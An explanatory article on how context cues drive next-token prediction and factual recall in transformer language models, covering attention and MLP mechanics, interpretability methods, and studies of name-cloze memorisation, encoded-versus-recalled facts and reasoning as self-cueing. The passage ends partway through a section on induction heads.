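# How context cues shape next-token prediction and factual recall in transformer language models

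## What the model computes when it predicts the next word

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. To write an answer, the software around the model picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

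The probabilities depend on the prompt, meaning all the text so far. A cue is any word or phrase in the prompt that changes the probability of a particular next token. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" together make "Italy" a very likely next token. The prompt doesn't contain "Italy", so its link to these words must come from the model's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model.

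Researchers break a fact like this into three parts. The Colosseum is the subject, "is in the country of" expresses the relation, and Italy is the attribute. Factual recall means producing an attribute that is stored in the model's weights but missing from the prompt. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) gave the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" to Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third, followed by "Egypt" (14th), "Greece" (16th), "ancient" (34th) and "ruins" (98th). Of these seven tokens, only "Italy" fits both the subject and the relation. "Albania", "Egypt" and "Greece" fit the relation because they are countries, but they are unrelated to the Colosseum. "Rome", "ancient" and "ruins" fit the subject but are not countries.

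### From text to vectors

The first step is to split the text into tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Answers can also be split, so a measured probability for an answer is often the probability of its first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

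The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), in a table with one row per token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two models that Geva and colleagues studied, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. A token's embedding is the same wherever it occurs, so at this stage the vector for "of" contains no information about the Colosseum. A prediction from that vector alone could only reflect what tends to follow "of".

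The model's layers supply the rest. At every token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding and to which every layer adds its output:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Layers add to the vector and never overwrite it directly. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate, with no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

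One can picture the computation as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer built around this grid and demonstrates it on Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model. The grid for this model has 34 rows, and each cell holds a vector of 2,560 numbers.

### Attention heads and MLPs

Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head gives each position an attention weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and copies information from earlier positions to the current one in proportion to these weights. At the final "of" in the Colosseum sentence, one head might take most of its input from "Colosseum" and another from "country". The head copies a transformed version of the vector at each position, and its learned weights determine the transformation. Elhage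 and colleagues stress that choosing the source position and choosing what to copy are separate operations, with separate learned weights.

The other part is the MLP, a small feed-forward network. It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It doesn't use the vectors at other positions, so the vector at the last piece of "Colosseum" can affect the prediction at "of" only if attention carries information from it to that position.

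Much of the research starts from something like the view that attention moves information while MLPs store facts, which is only roughly right. Beckmann (2026), who uses the distinction between routing and transforming information in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, adds that attention heads can also recall facts, through the matrices that transform what they copy. The balance also differs between model families. In the experiments in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers in Qwen-based models contributed more than the MLPs to recall at the last token of the subject.

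### From the last vector to a probability

After the final layer, the model takes the vector at the last position, here "of", rescales it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z₁ to zₙ are the logits of the n tokens, the probability of token i is

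P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the vocabulary held only the three tokens that came out on top in Pythia-2.8B, with logits of 5, 3 and 2. (These logits are invented for the arithmetic.)

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 5 | 148.4 | 84.4% |
| Albania | 3 | 20.1 | 11.4% |
| Rome | 2 | 7.4 | 4.2% |

Each token's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, 175.9. "Italy" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Albania" because its logit is two points higher and exp(2) is about 7.4.

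If a cue raises the logit of "Rome" from 2 to 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of "Rome" rises to 24.5% and that of "Italy" falls to 66.5%, even though the logit of "Italy" is the same. A cue can therefore make an answer less likely just by raising the logit of a competing token. Raising all three logits by the same amount would not change any of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. This is why many experiments measure the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens instead of a single logit.

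The final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at that position, and the step from this vector to the logits is linear if we treat the rescaling as a constant. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the logit of "Italy" is then also a sum, with one term for every component. Many small contributions can therefore determine the prediction together, even if no single component does.

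### Why the order of the words matters

These language models are causal, meaning the vector at a position depends only on that position and the ones before it. Each head enforces this with a mask that sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the head computes its attention weights. Those positions then get a weight of exactly zero, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero.

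In the Colosseum sentence, the vectors at "Colosseum" are therefore the same in every layer whether the prompt continues "is in the country of" or "is in the city of". If the model adds stored facts about the Colosseum at that position, it does so without any information about the relation, and it has to select the country somewhere else. In "The country that contains the Colosseum is", the word "country" comes before the subject, so the vector at "Colosseum" can depend on it.

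"Before" here refers to dependence, not clock time. The computer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, layer by layer. The vector at "of" in layer 20 can draw on the vector at "Colosseum", including everything the first 19 layers have added to it. It can also draw on the vector at "country", which may have picked up information about the Colosseum some layers earlier. In the grid picture, a change to one cell can spread only upward and to the right.

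### What training rewards

In the main phase of training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of text and adjust its weights so as to raise the probability of the token that really comes next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With the invented numbers above, a text that goes on with "Italy" costs 0.17, and one that goes on with "Rome" costs 3.17. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A page that wrongly places the Colosseum in Greece pushes the weights toward "Greece" by the same rule, and Beckmann points out that the associations a model stores can simply be wrong. (Chat models go through later stages of training as well, in which whole replies count.)

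The training rule helps explain why facts end up in the weights. Many texts continue in ways that depend on where the Colosseum is, and weights that link the Colosseum to its location get a lower penalty on all of them. But the rule doesn't determine what form that link takes. Elhage and colleagues show with very small transformers that models with the same training goal can compute different things. A model with no layers, just an embedding and an unembedding, can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A model with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs can also learn patterns with a gap, where an earlier token A and the current token B together raise the probability of C.

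A language model is trained to predict the next word, but that goal doesn't explain how it makes the prediction. The goal doesn't show that the model holds nothing beyond counts of neighbouring words, and a correct "Italy" doesn't show that it holds the fact in a form it could use in any other sentence. Finding out what the model holds requires examining its weights and vectors.

### The tools behind the evidence

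Looking inside a model requires access to its vectors and weights, so most of this research uses models with public weights, usually fairly small ones. Researchers repeatedly use five methods.

The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. The result is a ranking of tokens that roughly indicates what the model would predict at that depth. The method produces implausible tokens in some models, so researchers have built variants that first convert the vector into the form used at the last layer.

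Direct logit attribution does the same for a single component. It multiplies the output of one head or MLP by the unembedding column for a token such as "Italy" to get the amount the component adds to that token's logit. It measures only the direct contribution, so a head that works by changing a later MLP's output may score close to zero.

In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, such a patch changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". A change in the output is evidence that the vector matters, but an unchanged output is harder to interpret because later components sometimes compensate for the patch.

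Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced for factual recall, blocks the direct path from one position to another. The experimenter uses the mask described above to set the attention score for that pair of positions to minus infinity in a group of layers, then measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. If it falls a lot, needed information was travelling along that path in those layers. If it does not, the information may have travelled through a third position instead.

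A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vector, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the vector, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) describes this as a main limitation of the method in *Probing Classifiers*. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes of an older type of network recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the task the network had learned.

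The same caution applies to the logit lens and its variants, which also read vectors without changing them. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and similar prompts about other American cities. Using a variant of the logit lens, they could read "Texas" at "Dallas" from about layer 6 and at the final "is" from layer 23. They then edited the vectors, replacing the part that read as one state with a part that read as another. Editing at the city's name in layer 21 produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 trials, while editing at the final token did so in at most 8%. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because an edit can also fail by missing the part of the vector that the model uses. But on the Dallas question, the edit at "is" made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", which suggests that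 the edit reached the output and that the step from state to capital had used the vector at "Dallas".

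## How much a contextual cue changes the probability of a name

To measure a cue's effect on a name, one compares the probability that the model gives the name when the cue is in the prompt with the probability it gives when the cue is missing:

effect = log P(name | context with the cue) − log P(name | context without the cue)

The vertical bar means "given". With natural logarithms, a cue that doubles the name's probability has an effect of 0.69, and one that multiplies it by ten has an effect of 2.3. A cue that makes the name less likely has a negative effect. In the invented example with "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", the cue that raised the logit of "Rome" had an effect of 1.76 on "Rome" and −0.24 on "Italy".

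This measure is closely related to pointwise mutual information (PMI), an older statistic for how strongly two words go together:

PMI(name, cue) = log [P(name and cue) / (P(name) × P(cue))] = log P(name | cue) − log P(name)

If the cue is the whole context, its effect has the same form as the PMI. If the prompt contains other words, the effect corresponds to the PMI given those words. Researchers usually compute PMI from counts in a collection of texts, so it is minus infinity for a name and a cue that never occur together. The cue's effect is computed from the model's probabilities instead. Because a model gives every token some probability, the effect is always finite, and it can be positive even for a pair that never occurred together in training.

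To measure the name's probability without the cue, an experimenter also has to choose how to remove the cue. They can delete the words or replace them with neutral text or a marker, but each method changes something else about the prompt, such as its length or grammar.

### Combining two cues

Suppose a model reads a passage from a novel with a character's name missing and has to supply it. The candidates are "Okonkwo", the main character of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, and "John". All the numbers in this example are invented. Before any cue, the odds are 1:100 for "Okonkwo" against "John". The passage mentions yams, which are 20 times as common in passages about Okonkwo as in passages about a John. It also mentions machetes, which are 10 times as common. These two numbers are likelihood ratios, and if the cues are independent, the odds are multiplied by both:

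1/100 × 20 × 10 = 2

The odds are now 2:1 for "Okonkwo". Independent here means that, among passages about the same character, those that mention yams are no more likely than the others to mention machetes. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum: −4.61 + 3.00 + 2.30 = 0.69.

Now suppose the passage mentions the yams again in other words instead of mentioning machetes. The repetition adds no information, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1/100 × 20, or 1:5, which means "John" is still the better guess. Most real cues fall between these two cases, since a passage about planting yams is more likely than most to mention farm tools.

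A well-trained model should often come close to the odds that the rule would give for its training texts, but it need not perform this calculation or keep a separate prior or a table of likelihood ratios. It could well count a repeated cue twice. The rule is a useful standard for comparison. If removing either of two cues alone hardly changes the odds, but removing both changes them a lot, the cues largely duplicate each other.

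### Restoring a missing name

Experiments on real books mostly report accuracy, the share of answers that are right, because the companies behind the largest models often don't give access to the probabilities. Accuracy is a coarser measure because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. A cue that raises a name's probability from 0.1% to 20% has an effect of 5.3, but the top answer stays the same if another name has 30%. When two names are almost equally likely, a cue with an effect of less than 0.1 can change the top answer.

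*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called name cloze. The researchers took passages of 40 to 60 tokens from 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names, and they replaced that name with a marker. GPT-4 correctly restored Okonkwo's name in a passage about his family going out to plant yams. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name in the set, would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the task using only the information in the passages and got none right.

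GPT-4 correctly filled in 98% of the missing names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% in the first Harry Potter book. It averaged 24.4% for novels published before 1923 and 2.0% for English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. The passages were all of the same kind, so how well a passage cues a name depends on what the model has stored about the book. The rank correlation between a book's score and the number of Google results for exact phrases from it was 0.74 for works published before 1928 and 0.37 for later works. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both its presence on the web and the model's score.

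The researchers used PMI to find the names most closely tied to the books GPT-4 knew best and to those it knew least. When GPT-4 made a mistake on a different set of books, it was far more likely to give a name tied to the books it knew best than one tied to the books it knew least. The books in the training data therefore also affect a name's starting odds, before any contextual cue changes them.

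The near-perfect score on *Alice* calls for some caution, because a model that recognises the book can guess "Alice" and usually be right. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) sampled passages so that common names didn't dominate. They used 20 English novels, the official Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations, and new machine translations into six languages with no published version they could find. GPT-4o restored 38.6% of the names in English, 19.7% in the official translations and 6.3% in the new ones. On books published in 2024, which the models had probably not seen in training, accuracy was close to zero. Although 6.3% is low, the exact wording of those passages cannot have been in the training data, so a cue can have some effect without repeating a memorised string.

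Srivastava and colleagues also shuffled the words of each passage. Name-cloze accuracy fell by 11.7 percentage points in English and by as little as 1.1 points in the new translations, where accuracy was already low. Shuffling changes only the order of the words, so a passage's strength as a cue depends partly on which words it contains and partly on their order.

In another task from the same study, models were asked to identify the title and author of a passage. On average, they identified 63.8% of the English passages when the character's name was visible and 33.6% when it was hidden. For the new translations, the figures were 36.5% and 6.7%. The models did about as poorly on passages that never contained a character's name as on those with a hidden name, which suggests that the loss comes from the missing name and not from the odd-looking marker.

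GPT-4o identified the title and author of 92.3% of the English passages but restored only 38.6% of the missing names. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the fill-in format, which is a poor fit for a model trained to continue text. But the 92.3% is for passages that still contained the name, so the two tasks differed in their cues as well as their format.

### The original text as a cue

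When a model fails to restore a name in a name cloze test, the test cannot show whether the model stored nothing about the book or the passage was too weak a cue. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark built to distinguish these cases. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten tasks that vary the cues but keep the fact the same.

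One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed in 1985 by three former members of the band Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. For the strongest cue, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and had it continue. In a variant, they ended the same text with a question about the bassist. Across the facts, the preceding text had a median length of about 100 words and never contained the answer. The researchers counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights, if the model answered correctly more than half the time in either task.

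They then asked short questions without the surrounding text. Two direct questions asked for the entity that comes later in the source, here the bassist, and two reverse questions asked for the one that comes first, here the band. In each pair, one question stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and the other was phrased as a user might ask it. A fact counted as known only if, again, more than half of the answers to each of the four questions were right. The remaining four tasks were multiple-choice versions of these questions.

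The researchers tested 13 models and drew eight answers per task, both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They always turned thinking off when testing for encoding, so that a model could not work out an answer it hadn't stored. The table gives the results for six of the models, as percentages of the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and recalled without thinking | Encoded and recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
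|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Size mattered most for encoding. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share it had encoded but could not recall grew. The newest models in the study were Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones have appeared since, so the percentages may no longer hold for the best models available.

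Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact needs one success in two tasks to count as encoded, but four in four to count as known. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, because they have the same answer as the tasks with the left context. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. For the other 17% or so, it gave the answer when shown the original text but not reliably when asked a short question. It may still have had some chance of giving the answer, since a model that answers correctly three times in eight also fails the test.

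Losing context reduced recall most for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21.3 points. Earlier work had mostly attributed errors on rare facts to missing knowledge. These models had encoded most of the rare facts in the test, but a short question was too weak a cue to recall many of them. However, the benchmark covers only facts from Wikipedia, and a fact that appears on a single obscure web page could be much rarer than any of these.

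The direction of the question also mattered. On encoded facts, GPT-5 got 82.9% right in the direct form and 74% in the reverse form, and 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The gap remained when the researchers included all the facts, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. Including all the facts was a useful check because the encoding tasks share their answer with the direct questions, so selecting only encoded facts could have favored the direct form.

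In the multiple-choice versions the reverse questions were no harder. Nine models did better on them than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Here the prompt contains the right answer along with three wrong ones, so the model only has to prefer one name over three others. In the open question, the same name has to beat every other name the model might produce. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and fail to recall it in one. The result does show that the link affects the choice of answer, although a model can also do well on multiple choice by ruling out names that fit the question badly. (Why the gap arises is the subject of a later section.)

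Rewording a question made no measurable difference. The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing Wikipedia's wording with the more natural one, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Wording could still matter for individual facts if gains on some cancel out losses on others. The rewording also left the main cues in place, since both versions of a question share their most informative words. Both direct questions about Paterson, for example, contain "bassist", "Friends Again" and "Love and Money".

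### Reaching a fact through another sentence

More context doesn't always help. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compares direct questions with questions that reach the same fact through a short story. In the direct version, the question is where a country's capital is located. In the story version, a person with a made-up name arrives in the country and heads for its political capital, and the question is which city that person goes to. To answer, the model has to connect the person to the country before it can use the country as a cue.

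The researchers tested nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts in five languages. Accuracy was usually lower with the story, but the size of the drop varied a lot. For capitals in English, Gemma 3 12B fell from 92.6% to 80.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 92.0% to 89.9%. A person's native language was one of the most sensitive relations in small models. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on it fell from 93.8% to 79.2% in English and from 60.0% to 35.4% in Arabic. Accuracy on questions about continents hardly changed, perhaps because there are so few to choose from.

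Scores rose on some relations. Qwen3 8B went from 78.3% to 85.0% on people's citizenship in English, and several models did better on product manufacturers, although with only 35 products, a change of three answers moves the score by more than 8 points. Larger models generally lost less than smaller ones, but on capitals the two larger Gemma models lost more than the smallest. Replacing the made-up names with real ones had no consistent effect.

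The wording of the stories may account for some of the drop. The test has 336 facts about capitals, more than the number of countries in the world, so some of the places are probably states or provinces. For those, the story's phrase "the country's political capital" describes the wrong city. Liu and colleagues counted the facts that a model got right when asked directly and wrong in the story, but either the extra step or the wording could have caused those errors.

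How much a context helps seems to depend much more on what it contains than on how long it is. This may explain why these results differ from those of WikiProfile, where extra text brought out facts that short questions missed. The text in WikiProfile was about the subject and contained further facts about it. A story about someone travelling to a country adds very little about the country, and its other words can make competing answers more probable. However, the two studies used different models and different facts.

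### Cues that the model writes itself

A model can also add cues to its own context by writing out its reasoning ("thinking") before it answers. In WikiProfile, thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2 for GPT-5, and the gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

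Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked why reasoning before answering helps with simple questions, which don't need to be broken into steps. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge is the same in both cases. One possible explanation is that the extra tokens, whatever their content, give the model more computation before it answers. Another, which the researchers call factual priming, is that the model recalls related facts while reasoning, and these act as cues for the answer.

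One experiment tested the effect of computation alone by replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the SimpleQA-Verified question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the length itself makes a difference. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

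One test of priming used a list of facts extracted from the model's reasoning, leaving out any that restated the question or gave away the answer. With reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better when given this list than when given meaningless text of similar length. The meaningless text is the "context without the cue" in this comparison. Unlike deleting the facts, it keeps the amount of computation about the same.

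For one question, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered "Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev". The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list without letting it reason. It still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

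How much of the benefit comes from priming depends on the measure. Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. On that measure, filler never matched real reasoning, while the list of facts recovered most of the gain. For a single answer, they report 27.9% and 56.9% with ordinary reasoning on the two sets of questions, only slightly above the 26.2% and 55.4% with filler. If these figures are comparable, most of the improvement in a single answer comes from the extra computation, and priming mainly helps the model produce answers it would otherwise almost never give.

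The facts that a model recalls can also be wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to more errors of both kinds, and the difference was much smaller when the researchers compared several attempts at the same question, but it didn't disappear. They didn't insert false facts into otherwise identical reasoning, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with the list. (A later section covers cues that mislead.)

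Models don't necessarily write the cues that would help them most. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions with and without an added instruction to think step by step. They found that the models recalled facts better with the instruction, though they don't need it for mathematics or programming. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can teach a model to reason in ways that help it recall more of what it has stored. The reasoning that most improves recall need not be a logical argument, or even make sense to a human reader, as long as it makes the right answer more likely.

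## How attention weights the words of the context

Only attention carries information between positions, so the effect of an earlier cue depends on how much weight the attention heads give to its position and what they copy from there.

### One head, step by step

Take a single head at the last position of "The Colosseum is in the country of". Let x₁ to xₙ be the residual-stream vectors at the n positions of the prompt, so that xₙ is the vector at the final "of". The head has four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O, and its calculation has six steps:

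1. Multiply the vector at the current position by Q to get the query, q = Qxₙ.
2. Multiply the vector at every position j by K to get its key, kⱼ = Kxⱼ.
3. Compute a score for every position, sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d. The dot product q · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and d is the length of these vectors, often 64 or 128.
4. Turn the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).
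5. Multiply the vector at every position by V to get its value, vⱼ = Vxⱼ, and add up the values in proportion to the weights: r = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ.
6. Multiply r by O and add the result to the residual stream at the current position.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. A dot product of long vectors tends to be large because it sums many terms, and large scores push the softmax towards giving all the weight to one position. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores were ten times as large, the top position would get a weight of more than 0.999.

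Many models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, so the score can depend on the distance between two words as well as their content.

### Choosing a position and choosing what to copy

The six steps fit into one line:

head output = a₁OVx₁ + … + aₙOVxₙ, where aⱼ is the softmax of (xₙᵀQᵀKxⱼ) / √d

The matrices Q and K occur only in the attention weights, always as the product QᵀK, called the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines how much the head takes from each position. V and O occur only as the product OV, called the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream per unit of attention weight.

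Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show how separate an attention head's choice of positions is from what it copies from them. A model runs once while all its attention weights are recorded, then runs again with those weights fixed at the recorded values. If the model has no MLPs, and we ignore the rescaling of vectors between layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. All the non-linear behaviour of such a model therefore comes from how attention chooses positions.

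In one-layer models without MLPs, researchers could multiply out the matrices and list which tokens affected which. In one case, a single head raised the probability of "nes" after the token "K" when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text. This helps the model complete "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament, even if that name isn't in the prompt. The head's QK circuit gives weight to "Israel" when the current token is "K", and its OV circuit then raises the logit for "nes".

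The separation also causes errors. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", the head gives weight to "keep", and the information it copies from "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The OV circuit has no access to the current token, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models. They expect larger models to have them too, although other components probably mask some of the effect.

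### When the lower weight has the larger effect

An attention head's effect on the logit of a name depends on both the weight it gives each earlier word and that word's value. Suppose that, at the position where a model must predict "Okonkwo", a head gives three earlier words scores of 2, 1 and 0. The fifth column of the table shows how much each word's value would add to the logit of "Okonkwo" if the word had a weight of 1. The numbers are invented.

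| Word | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Effect on the logit at weight 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| family | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| yams | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 |
| went | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

"Family" has almost three times the attention weight of "yams", so it would look like the most important word in a picture of the weights, but "yams" contributes more than twice as much to the logit of "Okonkwo". The head adds 1.07 to that logit in total, which multiplies the odds of "Okonkwo" against any other name by 2.9 if the head leaves the other name's logit unchanged.

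### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights are easy to display, and many researchers have used them to explain which words led to a prediction. Jain and Wallace objected to this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied classifiers, mostly for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The main model in the dispute was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top.

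"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out, while those other measures agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace could also replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They argued that if two different sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can be the explanation for it.

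Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but challenged the result about replacing weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the model that computes them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Its success is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that any trained model would produce those weights.

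To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded on all four datasets they tried, with almost no loss of accuracy, although the weights differed less for a given change in the predictions than in the earlier search. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler classifier that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 (where 1 is perfect) with equal weights for all words, 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter that the replacements mostly lacked. On one medical dataset, however, both sets worked equally well.

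They also tested whether the classifiers needed attention by making all the weights equal. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a task about diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one about news topics. If a model does as well with equal weights, being able to rearrange its weights is little evidence about whether attention explains its predictions.

The two sides were partly using different standards. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it describes what the model computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights can still serve as plausible explanations, but that researchers should hesitate to treat them as the one faithful explanation because alternatives exist. That seems right for these classifiers. Transformer language models give more reasons for caution because they have many heads and layers. A high weight on "country" doesn't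 necessarily mean that the head is using that word, because the vector at that position may already contain information about the Colosseum.

### Correcting the weights and testing them

One way to account for the size of the values, proposed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), is to multiply each weight by the length of the transformed vector that the head copies. The correction can be large. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the vector produced by the full weight of 1 on a value of length 1.

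The correction matters most for positions that a head attends to by default. Elhage and colleagues observed that when no earlier token matches a head's query, the head often puts its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The raw attention weight is then high, even though the head moves almost no information from that token.

Length is also a limited measure, because a long vector can point in a direction unrelated to the name. The fifth column in the "Okonkwo" table avoids this problem by measuring the effect on one logit. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a similar idea by removing words and recording how soon the classifier's decision changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when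 that weight changes, predicted the important words better than the weight alone. The last column of the table gives this product for the head.

All of these calculations use a single, undisturbed run. A causal test, such as activation patching or attention knockout, alters the run, and its outcome depends on what the experimenter changes. Suppose the experimenter knocks out attention to "family". The remaining weights must still add up to 1, so "yams" rises to 0.73 and "went" to 0.27, and the head's contribution to "Okonkwo" rises from 1.07 to 2.19. If the experimenter instead keeps the weights fixed and sets the value at "family" to zero, the contribution falls to 0.73. Both results are correct, because "family" adds a little to the logit through its value but also takes weight away from a much better cue.

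A causal test on a whole model also includes the effects of later layers, which may compensate for the change. Such tests are therefore better evidence about the final prediction than any picture of the attention weights, but they make it harder to identify which component was responsible.

### Induction heads

Researchers understand the attention patterns of some heads well. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the head raises the probability of "Sally".

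Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a two-layer model without MLPs. It needs a head in each layer:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" takes most of its input from the token just before it. It adds the information "the previous token was Aunt" to the vector at "Sally".
2. In the second layer, the query of the induction head at the second "Aunt" matches keys that contain this information. The position of "Sally" gets a high score.
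3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies "Sally" and raises its logit.

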